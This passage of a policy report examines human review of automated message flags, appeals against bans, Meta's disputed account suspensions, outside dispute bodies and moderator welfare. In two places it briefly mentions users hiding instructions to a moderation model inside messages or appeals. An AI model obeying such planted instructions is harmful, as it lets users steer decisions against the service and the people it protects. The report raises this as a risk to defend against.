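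The most detailed evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. A second model had already judged the sentences, and the experiment focused on 280 it was unsure about, much as a filter passes its uncertain flags to reviewers. The model was right about 60% of these. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time.

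Nine other groups each saw a different selection of the model's work. Those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the model was right but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The only form of help that significantly raised accuracy, to 73.3%, was the model's search results and quotations from web pages, with no verdict. This helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

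In a later round with more experienced people from the same pool, even the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full package, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A service shouldn't assume that a screen that helps new reviewers will also help experienced ones.

Studies of moderation suggest something similar. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people recruited online each judged whether 28 conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They always saw a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and with that alone they were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a strong model's prediction did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.2%, although the prediction carried more useful information than any other aid in the experiment. A different model, trained to pick out features of the conversation that the recommendation had missed, raised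 accuracy to 60.9%. Trained reviewers would presumably start well above 50%, so the comparison between aids matters more than the scores.

Explanations shown with a post can help reviewers or mislead them. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to judge 30 posts, 20 of which a classifier had misclassified. Explanations written by experts improved accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on posts with hidden prejudice and by 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. Explanations by the language model GPT-3.5 improved accuracy on the posts with hidden prejudice by only 2.4 points, largely because 40% of them were wrong. For one toxic post that GPT-3.5 had explained as harmless, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. Explanations also raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

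Professional moderators may be harder to mislead with wrong explanations. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) gave 25 Snapchat moderators 2,400 posts each. Some posts came alone, some with the general rule they supposedly broke, and some with the offending words marked and labelled, for example as the target or the insult. The general rule did not affect the moderators' speed, but the marked words cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 1.34 seconds. Neither type of explanation changed accuracy, even when the explanation was wrong.

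That is encouraging, but 90% of those posts broke the rules, so a moderator who agreed with every flag would usually have been right. At the invented example service, eleven in twelve flags are false, so a moderator who did the same would wrongly uphold most of them. Calabrese and colleagues didn't test a queue where most flags are false.

The effort of disagreeing also affects reviewers' decisions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, while bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The task was not moderation, but the lesson easily applies to it. If a reviewer can confirm a flag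 with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, the service is encouraging false confirmations.

A sensible screen would first show the reviewer the message, its context and the rule, and ask for a provisional decision. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that people rely less on a machine's advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. After making that decision, the reviewer could see which words triggered the flag, in case they had overlooked something. The system can use the classifier's score to order the queue without showing it to the reviewer.

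### Agreement between reviewers

Two careful reviewers may also reach different decisions. *Venire* (Koshy and Choi, 2024) cites findings that moderators in online communities disagree at "modest, but concerning rates", usually without noticing, because only one moderator handles each case.

A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when violations are rare, since two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Researchers correct for this with a measure called kappa:

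kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets, both for scams and for adult content, but kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. If raw agreement on scams had been exactly 97%, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that chance alone would have produced 96% agreement. Agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral was moderate.

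Reviewers can still disagree when the rules are detailed. *HateModerate* (2023) had annotators check whether posts matched particular clauses of a hate speech policy. They agreed about 90% of the time on both hateful and harmless examples, but their agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the harmless ones.

Several readers can correct each other's mistakes. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, individuals judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while majority votes were correct for 80.6%. But each additional reader is another stranger who sees a private conversation. Koshy and Choi's system, Venire, offers a way to limit this. It learns from past decisions which cases moderators are likely to disagree about, so that a panel can review those. Moderators who tried it resolved difficult cases more confidently, though this doesn't show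 that they were right more often. A messaging service could use the same method to decide which cases need a second reader before milder actions, while still requiring one for every suspension or report.

### Language models as assistants

A reviewer may need to read hundreds of messages to judge a grooming flag. Kath and colleagues describe how language models can summarise this evidence, identify the relevant policy clause and draft the explanation for a decision. One system in their survey, LLM-Mod, was good at finding problematic passages and defining key terms, but its verdicts could be inconsistent. This suggests using a model to find relevant passages while the reviewer makes the decision.

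Summaries can mislead reviewers. In a study by Meguellati (2025) that Kath and colleagues cover, language models often cleaned up or censored toxic expressions when they explained them, and so left out the evidence of harm. A summary that turns a threat into "the sender expressed frustration" could lead a reviewer to dismiss a real violation. A summary could also omit the line that shows a threat was a quotation. In a grooming case, it would be safer to list the messages in which an adult asked about age, pictures or secrecy, each linked to the original, than to summarize them in prose. The reviewer could then read the actual words, as the people who did best in the fact-checking experiment could.

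Kath and colleagues also report that a debate between models acting as prosecutor, defender and judge improved decisions on ambiguous content. People may benefit less from such debates. When Jain and colleagues showed human raters opposing arguments by the same model, the raters did no better than they had alone, although the model no longer misled them.

Reasons drafted by a model could also mislead a reviewer who sees them before deciding, as similar explanations misled people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Today's models write better explanations than GPT-3.5 did, but their mistakes may be harder to notice when the writing is more fluent. The reviewer should therefore decide first and let the model draft the reasons from that decision. A model can also check reasons that a reviewer has written. Kath and colleagues report that, in large randomised trials in academic peer review, automated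 feedback of this kind led people to write more specific comments.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that companies shouldn't go further and let the model decide, with the rules as its instructions. The developer's own instructions to the model take priority over the service's, so a written rule doesn't reliably control the result. Users can also try to manipulate the model with instructions hidden in their messages. And because a language model can't be held responsible for a decision, Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist people. The paper offers arguments rather than experimental results. Better models may reduce the technical problems, but the objection about responsibility would remain, because a user with a grievance needs somebody who can answer for the decision.

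It is also debatable whether the limit on text-scanning software in the EU's interim regulation covers a summary that a model writes after a message is flagged.

### The mistakes that remain

Reviewers at the example service receive 5,450 flags a day. Suppose they wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags and wrongly dismiss 5% of the true ones. These rates are also invented.

| | True flags | False flags |
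|---|---|---|
| Reviewers receive | 450 | 5,000 |
| Reviewers confirm | about 428 | 100 |
| Reviewers dismiss | about 22 | 4,900 |

The service now acts on about 528 messages a day instead of 5,450, and precision rises from 8.3% to 81%. However, reviewers let through about 22 violations, in addition to the 50 that the filter missed.

This result depends heavily on how often reviewers defer to the system when its flag is wrong. If they confirmed 10% of the false flags instead of 2%, they would confirm 500 of them, and precision would fall to 46%. More than half of the people punished would then have done nothing wrong, even though an employee had checked every case.

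If a second reader checked all 528 confirmed flags and the readers' mistakes were unrelated, only two of the 100 false confirmations would remain, but the service would also lose another 21 correct confirmations. In practice, readers' mistakes are often related. If half of the 100 come from messages that would mislead anyone missing a particular piece of context, at least 50 will remain no matter how many people without that context review them.

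With a single reviewer, the service still wrongly punishes about 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year. Many of them could supply the missing context, as Mark tried to do, so they need an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

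## Telling the user, hearing the appeal and going to an outside body

People can appeal only if they know what the service did and which message it objected to, so a fair appeal process begins with a notice that states both.

Marta, who forwarded her sister a threat from her husband, was lucky that her next message explained it. If she had explained it by phone instead, two reviewers would have read the threat with nothing around it to show that somebody else had written it. They would have confirmed the flag, and the service would have blocked the message and suspended her account for 30 days. Marta could have cleared this up in one sentence if she had known what she was accused of.

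### What a notice should contain

The notice should identify the message, the rule it supposedly broke and the action taken. It should also state whether software or a person made the decision, and how and by when Marta can contest it. She needs to know the specific rule to see which argument could help. If she learns only that she broke the rules on violence, she may protest that she is not a violent person, when the useful point is that the rule allows quotations.

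The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) contains a similar list. The Board is an independent panel, funded by Meta, that reviews the company's moderation decisions. It wants users to get prompt notice in a language they understand, and to learn what part automation played and whether a government asked for the review. It also wants people who have lost an account to still be able to see the reasons.

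Marta's notice could read:

> We have blocked a message you sent to Ana on 14 May at 21:40 and suspended your account until 13 June. The message begins "If you leave me", and you can tap here to read all of it. Software flagged it, and two employees read it and decided that it broke rule 4: "Users may not state an intention to cause serious harm to a person." The rule lets you quote someone else's threat to report it or ask for help. If we got this wrong, you can tell us why by 14 November, without logging in. Someone who has not worked on your case will answer within two days. Until then you can still read and download your chats. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

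Quoting Marta's own messages to her reveals nothing new, but her husband might see her phone, and a lock-screen preview could show him that she has passed on his threat. The alert should therefore say only that she has a notice about her account, and the text should appear after she unlocks the phone.

A notice about a suspected abuse image should describe the image rather than show it, because showing it would create another copy. "A photograph of a child that you sent on 12 May at 18:05" is enough for a parent to recognise a picture they took for a doctor. The label "Child sexual exploitation" is not enough on its own, because it could refer to a photograph, a link, a conversation or something a hacker did with the account.

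### When the service can hold back details

Some notices would put a victim at risk. If a man threatens his former partner in a one-to-one chat and then receives a notice that quotes the threat, he can easily guess who reported him. The service can instead name only the rule and the month, and wait a little before acting if the delay is safe. He can still appeal, and the reviewer still sees everything. But he has to argue without knowing which message he is defending, so the reviewer should look for innocent explanations he might have offered.

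An investigation can also justify temporarily withholding details from the user. The service should ask the police for a written request with an end date, check on that date whether they still need secrecy, and send the details once they don't. Meanwhile, it should at least tell the user that the account is suspended and how to appeal, since they will notice the suspension anyway.

The sample notice deliberately leaves out whether the service has reported Marta to the police. If the service included the line "We have not reported you to any authority" in every harmless case, a real abuser would take its absence as a warning. The service needs to disclose reports in a separate notice, once doing so would no longer endanger a child or an investigation.

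A general reference to privacy or security is a poor reason for not explaining a flag to the user. Mackenzie Blake, a Maryland college student whose Instagram account Meta disabled over alleged child exploitation, said the company told her it couldn't explain "due to privacy and security reasons". WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* quotes her reply that it was her own account. A service may have to hide the signals its spam filter looks for, because spammers would avoid them, but it can nearly always tell people which of their own messages it objected to. An employee should approve each decision to withhold an explanation and record the reason, so that withholding does not become the default.

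### The appeal step by step

1. *Finding a way in.* Marta can't open the app, so the service also sends the notice by text message or email, with a link to a page that works without her account. This page must not let anyone change a password or an email address. According to Constantin, hackers turned Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. A page that only accepts appeals and shows their progress gives a thief little to steal.

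2. *Explaining what happened.* Marta gets a text box and a few choices taken from the exceptions in the rule, such as "I was quoting someone". The Oversight Board suggests choices of this kind for satire and news reporting. She writes, "My husband sent me this. I forwarded it to my sister because I was scared." The service shouldn't ask for a passport, and it must not ask anyone to resend a suspected abuse image.

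3. *Bringing in a new reviewer.* Someone who took no part in the first decision reads the message, the rule and Marta's explanation, and makes a provisional decision before seeing what colleagues concluded. The reviewer could guess the earlier result from the fact that someone has appealed. To make this harder, the same people can also hear appeals from recipients whose reports the service rejected, so that an appeal does not always follow a punishment.

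4. *Checking the explanation.* If Marta's husband sent the threat through the same service, she can let the reviewer open that one message in her chat with him. If he sent it elsewhere, the reviewer can ask when and how. Anyone can claim to have been quoting, so a good answer to a specific question helps more than a long first statement.

5. *Keeping access in the meantime.* A suspended user should be able to read and download contacts, photographs and chats, though not files that the service suspects are illegal. The service must also stop any automatic deletion until the deadlines for an appeal and an outside complaint have passed. Otherwise Marta could win her appeal and get back an empty account.

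6. *Giving a reasoned answer.* Marta's answer could be, "You were quoting another person's threat to ask for help, which our rule allows." A refusal should respond to what the user wrote and explain where they can go next. "Your account doesn't follow our rules" does neither.

7. *Repairing the damage.* The service restores the account and asks Marta whether she still wants the message delivered. It removes the violation from her record, so that it doesn't count towards a later suspension, and undoes any restriction on linked accounts. If a wrong hash caused the flag, staff remove the hash and look for other people it affected.

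The suggested deadline for deciding an appeal against an account suspension is two days. If the service misses it, it should restore the account unless the case involves a possible danger to a child. The deadline can be longer for a single blocked joke and shorter for a blocked picture that someone is sending to a doctor.

### When the service rejects a recipient's report

A wrong decision can also harm the recipient of a message. Suppose a woman reports the message "Lovely school your daughter goes to." The reviewer reads it as a compliment and takes no action, not knowing that the sender is a former partner from whom she has hidden the school's name. If she has no way to tell the reviewer this, the service will keep making the same mistake with every veiled threat he sends.

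She needs nearly the same procedure as Marta: an answer that names the rule the reviewer applied, a box where she can explain her objection, and a different reviewer. On an encrypted service, she should also be able to add messages she left out of the first report. The answer must not reveal anything about the sender that she doesn't already know. If the second reviewer agrees with her and the service acts, the sender gets his own notice and appeal. A limit of one appeal per message, unless there is new information, would stop people from using reports to harass someone.

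The Oversight Board's case shows what can happen without such a route. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta didn't review them promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who had the account reviewed, but Meta removed only another post, a sexual insult. It identified the two threats after her contacts escalated the complaint a second time. The Board noted that someone without such connections would have had no recourse.

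Reviewers outside the companies often disagree with decisions to leave reported posts up. In one year, Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body described below, overturned 63% of the more than 2,100 such decisions it could examine. These were public posts, and organisations that monitor hate speech had submitted many of them, so the figure doesn't measure how often services wrongly reject reports about private messages.

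### The Meta bans of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, American local news stations began reporting that Meta had disabled accounts over child sexual exploitation and that the account owners denied the accusation. In Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, Linda O'Connor suspects that Meta disabled her account because of a photograph of her with her first great-grandchild. A restaurant owner guesses that the cause was a video in which she praised her young staff with the words "love these kids". O'Connor says Meta never told her which post or picture was the problem.

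Cambree Buschmann, a high school senior in Maryland who mostly posted about her artwork and friends, received the same accusation. Meta told her it would permanently delete her information and that she could not request another review, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, received a notice with nearly the same wording a week after she appealed a ban for fraud.

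Other people waited only minutes. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, concluded from the speed of the refusal that the appeal "was clearly not done by a person". CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* reports that he and another banned user then paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises direct support, and still got no help. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. Minutes after she appealed, she was told that the case was closed and she could not appeal again. SmarterArticles' blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays her story from The Canadian Press and CBC.

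Most of this is the users' side of the story, which outsiders cannot check without seeing what Meta saw. Some people who did share abuse images would also deny it. More than 65,000 people had signed a petition about disabled accounts by the time WMAR-2 News reported on the Board's decision, but a signature does not show that a ban was wrong. One campaign group, People Over Platforms, also has a stake in the matter. It started a petition this year and offers account recovery services, according to *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's summary of a New York Times report.

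Meta has admitted some mistakes. It told one Baltimore County family "We got this wrong" after a reporter asked about their daughter's Instagram account, which she used to show her dogs. Blake and another woman also got their accounts back after a station contacted Meta. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation after hackers seized them. Constantin reports that she sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only when The New York Times intervened.

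In October 2026, Meta removed accounts of the No Kings movement just before the movement's protests across the United States. Critics suspect suppression, but a Meta spokesman said that a spike in "reading" behaviour had triggered the removal and that the automated action "was clearly taken in error". The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports the Board's view that the accounts belonged in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for certain accounts, which would probably have prevented the error.

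These admissions show that Meta wrongly disabled some accounts and that publicity sometimes succeeded where an appeal had failed. They don't show how many of the disputed bans were wrong, or that private messages caused them. Users suspect public posts, hackers had taken over some accounts, and the No Kings removal resulted from how an account behaved. An account-wide ban still cuts off private conversations, and the lessons about notices and appeals apply to flags on messages too, but these cases are no basis for estimating how often a message filter is wrong.

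### Meta's answer

Meta describes a different process from the one its users describe. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) said people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. A second page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), states that expert teams make the final decision on those appeals.

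A refusal that arrives within minutes is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with that promise, because a hurried employee who looks only at a flagged picture can reject an appeal in seconds, just as software can. Ault's case came six months after the promise. When The Canadian Press asked about it, Meta didn't answer the questions directly and pointed to a blog post about its support tools. A notice stating whether a person or software had decided the appeal would have resolved the question.

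Meta also says its mistakes are becoming rarer. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), it credits AI with fewer wrongly disabled accounts and promises faster appeals, with AI assistance in eligible cases. In July 2026 a spokesman told The New York Times that the new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than staff and caught 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper had asked about. That may be true, but the figures are Meta's own. Even at that rate, the new tools would make 870 mistakes for every 1,000 that staff would have made, and the people affected would need someone to appeal to.

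Meta's AI support assistant, which Meta began rolling out worldwide in March, mainly helps people with the process. It typically responds in under five seconds, and it can explain why Meta removed something, describe the options for an appeal and track the appeal's progress. This would help many of the people in these stories, but Meta's *Customer support* describes worldwide access only for people who are logged in. Logged-out access began with select cases in the United States and Canada, so a person with a disabled account elsewhere may have been unable to reach the assistant.

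### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a banned account

For years the Board could review single posts but not bans. On 4 June 2026 it issued its first decision on a permanently disabled account, and upheld the ban. The account belonged to the user who had threatened the journalist. Meta had restricted it ten times in the previous year, seven times for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. He was close to the number of violations at which Meta automatically disables an account, but Meta disabled his because of the two threats. The Board agreed that nothing milder would have protected the journalist.

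The Board's criticism therefore concerns Meta's system as a whole, and the ruling does not find that Meta had banned an innocent person. Some of Meta's published rules contradicted each other. One page warned that users might be unable to post for 30 days after five violations, while another said ten. On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between a ban on live broadcasts and permanent removal. The Board suggests a read-only period, when people could still see their account but not post. It also says Meta's slow response was unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if the company had reacted sooner.

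More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters had lost accounts over alleged child exploitation, and others described appeals that Meta rejected within moments. The Board treats these reports as anecdotal and did not investigate whether the bans were right. It drew on them for its principles on notices and appeals for the whole industry, but made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

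In its first response, Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban and promised to publish initial replies to the proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Meta had already promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement the ruling. Because the Board upheld the ban, that promise required no change to the appeals process.

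Ordinary users still can't take a disabled account to the Board, as Board member Michael McConnell confirms in a blog post on the pilot (*Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*). He does support using the AI assistant to explain decisions. On 2 December the Board announced another case referred by Meta. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. In this case, a person had reviewed the picture before Meta disabled the account, and the owner did not appeal. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases.

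### Whether people accept an automated appeal

When asked, people generally prefer a human reviewer. In *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022), participants chose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They favoured review by a person, a chance to take part and a quick result. They saw human review with a chance to take part as the fairest process because they expected it to lead to a proper understanding of their situation.

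Being able to appeal may not be enough to make a decision seem fair. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against a social media company's automated decision. Participants found the decision no fairer or more trustworthy with any form of appeal than with none. Many used the appeal to object to automated moderation itself or to how inconsistently the company applied its rules.

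In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision affected perceived legitimacy more than who had made it.

These participants hadn't lost their own accounts, and someone who has may care much more about reaching a person. Still, the experiments suggest that a company gains little by having a person sign a refusal that ignores what the user wrote. Users' acceptance of a decision is also a poor test of its accuracy, since they may accept a friendly reviewer's mistake or reject a correct decision from a program they dislike.

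### Whether a second model can hear the appeal

An appeal must involve more than sending the same message through the same model again. The Oversight Board considers it ineffective to rerun a decision through "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". A service can change the model or the inputs, and each change helps in a different way.

A different model, like a second human reader, corrects a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose all 100 people whom the example service wrongly punishes each day appeal to a model that is wrong about 10% of messages overall. If its mistakes are unrelated to the earlier ones, 10 people remain punished, but if it is wrong about half of the cases that the first decision got wrong, 50 do. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because most of its messages are easy. The service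 should test the second model on past decisions that people later reversed and also on correct ones, because a model that grants every appeal would get a perfect score on the reversed decisions alone.

Buying the second model from another company may not make it independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were strongly correlated even when different companies had built them. The study did not test appeals about private messages, but its results are a reason to measure independence rather than assume it.

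Giving the model new information is more promising. No model could detect from the message alone that Marta was quoting her husband, but most current language models would interpret her explanation correctly. It is harder to decide whether to believe the explanation, because an abuser can write "This was for the doctor" as easily as a parent can. People can also hide instructions to the model in their appeal, as Neumann and colleagues warned. A human reviewer may be fooled too, but can ask an unexpected question and is accountable for the decision.

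Speed is the best argument for a model. It can answer at three in the morning, in any of the languages it knows, before a blocked message has lost its purpose. It can also notice that 400 people have appealed about the same file within an hour, which may point to a wrong hash that no single reviewer would recognise. A service can use this speed without letting software have the last word if the model may grant some appeals but passes on those it would refuse:

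| What the user contests | What a model can do alone | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or blur | Grant or refuse | If the user asks again |
| Blocked link or spam | Release the message | Before a final refusal |
| Suspended account | Restore it if the cause was a known fault, such as a hash since removed | In all other cases |
| Suspected child abuse, grooming or a serious threat | Translate, sort and find relevant messages | Always |

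This division favours the user when a mistake would do little harm, and caution when it could be dangerous. Spammers might learn to write appeals that get the model to release their messages, so staff should check a sample of the appeals it grants. EU law already bars larger platforms from deciding complaints about public content by purely automated means.

### What Appeals Centre Europe could and could not decide

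People in the EU can take some disputes to a body outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under the Digital Services Act, handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube free of charge. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these results:

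| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default in the user's favour because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Staff overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions in which they saw the content. Counting defaults as victories for users would raise the figure to 88%, but a default means only that the platform didn't send the evidence.

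Most of the decisions behind this figure concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone complained. The Centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove a user's own content, and 35% of fewer than 150 decisions to suspend an account. The people who went to the Centre knew about it and thought they had a case, so none of these percentages can be applied to every removal or suspension.

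The shortage of evidence was worst for suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 14,000 requests about them after it began accepting these cases in June 2025, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram cases, or about 2%. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and some sent the text of the user's profile instead, which the Centre found of little use. The few suspensions the Centre could examine may not be typical, because nobody outside the companies knows how they differ from the rest.

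The procedure can work when a platform cooperates. For example, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. It sent the content to the Centre, whose staff found that it did not degrade any protected group. TikTok followed their recommendation to restore the content and remove the penalty.

A default decision gives the user much less. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and it has no consistent figures on how often platforms carry them out. It took 65 days on average to decide, so a suspended user can wait about two months, win by default and still have no account and no explanation. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards that might improve this.

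The Centre also can't help most of the people in the Meta cases described earlier, because it doesn't accept disputes about CSAM or hacked accounts. Yet someone who loses an account over alleged child exploitation perhaps needs an independent reviewer most.

### Why private messages are harder for outsiders

No messaging app is on the Centre's list of platforms, and the legal right to use an outside body like it rarely covers private chats. A messaging service could volunteer to accept such a body, but it would face problems that hardly arise with public posts.

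To judge Marta's message, an outside reviewer may need to read messages from her sister or her husband, neither of whom asked for a hearing. On an encrypted service, the company may have only the messages that a recipient reported, and if the phone itself blocked the message, it may have none. The company may also have deleted the evidence, which the EU's interim rules require it to do after 12 months at the latest. And it cannot just email a suspected abuse image to a dispute body, because possessing the image may be a crime.

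The outside reviewer could work inside the service's review system, with access to a single case and no way to copy anything. Marta would choose which messages to show, and the service would hide names and unrelated passages. This protects privacy better than sending files, but the service controls what appears on the screen, so the outside body would need to inspect the access log and confirm that it is seeing the same material as the first reviewers.

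For suspected abuse images, the reviewer would have to come from an organisation legally allowed to view them, such as a child protection hotline. The reviewer could report "illegal", "not illegal" or "can't tell" to the dispute body without sharing the image. The dispute body could then decide what to do about the account. This proposal would need a clear legal basis in each country.

Until something like it exists, people in Europe who cannot get a mistaken decision reversed can turn only to their data protection authority and the courts. A regulator can demand records that a user cannot, but it may take far longer than the user can wait.

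### Correcting a mistaken report to the police

If a service reports a parent's medical photograph and later accepts the parent's explanation, restoring the account doesn't correct the report. NCMEC and one or more police forces may already have the parent's name linked to a suspicion of child abuse.

The service should immediately send a correction to every organisation it reported to, quoting the original report number and explaining what was wrong. It could write, "The photograph in this report is a medical picture. A senior reviewer withdrew our suspicion on 3 June. Please attach this correction to the report and send it to everyone who received the report from you." Writing "We have restored the account" would not be enough, because it could mean only that the company had changed its mind about its own rules, and the police need to know whether the facts have changed.

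The company should tell officers about its doubts as quickly as it reported its suspicion, ideally before they search somebody's home. It should not demand that they close the case, because they may have other evidence and a convincing story may have fooled the reviewer. Wrong reports also take time away from real victims, and a prompt correction would let officers drop some of those reports sooner. According to CBS News, an investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that Meta's use of AI to flag abuse was inundating investigators with false claims, though this is one witness's account in a disputed case.

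Errors can also spread between companies. If the service created a hash from the photograph and added it to a shared list, every other service that uses the list may flag the picture, including when the parent sends it to the doctor again. Staff need to withdraw the hash and tell the organisations that received it.

Under Article 19 of the EU's GDPR, a company that corrects or deletes personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person the data is about asks. A separate EU directive covers police files. It lets people request correction or deletion but allows the police to refuse in order to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the supervisory authority to check.

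The user should receive a copy of the correction once it is safe to send one. A written admission of the mistake can help with an employer, a family court or a border officer who has seen the accusation. The service should also reopen an appeal if the police clear the user, even after the deadline. Google declined to do this for the San Francisco father. An officer's finding that there was no crime doesn't prove that the picture met the service's rules, but it is new evidence about the accusation that led Google to close his account.

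Other organisations may still hold data about a person after the company corrects its own records. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that Ireland's police had kept data about people after establishing that the reported material was not child abuse material. The service can't delete police files, but the person can use its written correction to ask the police to delete them.

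## Protecting the reviewers

Each added check puts a flagged message in front of another person. At the invented example service, reviewers open 5,450 messages a day, and 450 of these break the rules. If a second reader checks every confirmed flag, about 428 real violations are seen twice, so staff view violations about 878 times a day instead of 450. Appeals and sample checks add more viewings.

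Some of these messages contain videos of killings or pictures of abused children. The 5,000 false flags can also be unpleasant to review, because they include strangers' quarrels, nude pictures and medical worries.

### What is particular to private messages

Reviewers of private messages may read a threat to someone who lives with the sender, or a child's replies to an adult who is grooming them. After escalating such a case, they often never learn whether anyone helped, so the service should tell them the outcome when it hears of one. Reviewers who work in a language with few speakers may also recognise a neighbour, and should be able to hand the case to a colleague.

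Confidentiality makes it harder for reviewers to get support. Confidentiality laws or non-disclosure agreements bind many moderators, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) found in *I've Seen Enough* that moderators outside the United States who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This doesn't prove that talking helps, since people who feel worse may also withdraw. Still, a service has no good reason to forbid more disclosure than it must. Reviewers should be free to tell their family, doctor or union what kind of material they see and how it affects them, as long as they reveal nothing that could identify a user.

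Reviewers also face retaliation. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) summarises research which found that harassment and abuse of volunteer moderators is common. Someone who has lost an account over alleged child abuse has a stronger motive than most to look for the reviewer who made the decision. Notices should therefore give a case number and the contact details of a team that answers for the decision, but not the reviewer's name. If a case reaches court, the company should try to send a manager who can explain the records, and should pay for a lawyer if the reviewer has to testify.

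### What the mental-health studies measured

People often confuse three kinds of evidence: clinical interviews, questionnaires and testimony. A clinician can diagnose an illness in an interview. A questionnaire score above a cut-off means that the person probably has the illness and should see a clinician. Testimony can show what happened to somebody at work, but not how many colleagues had the same experience.

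Gauthier and colleagues used interviews and questionnaires. They compared 19 content moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours.

| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD: questionnaire score above the cut-off | 26% | 15% |
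| PTSD: current diagnosis after an interview | 1 person | Nobody |
| Depression: questionnaire score above the cut-off | 42% | 31% |
| Any mood disorder: current diagnosis after an interview | 3 people | Nobody |
| Major depression in the past: diagnosis after an interview | 11 people | 7 people |
| Hazardous drinking: questionnaire score above the cut-off | 11% | 38% |

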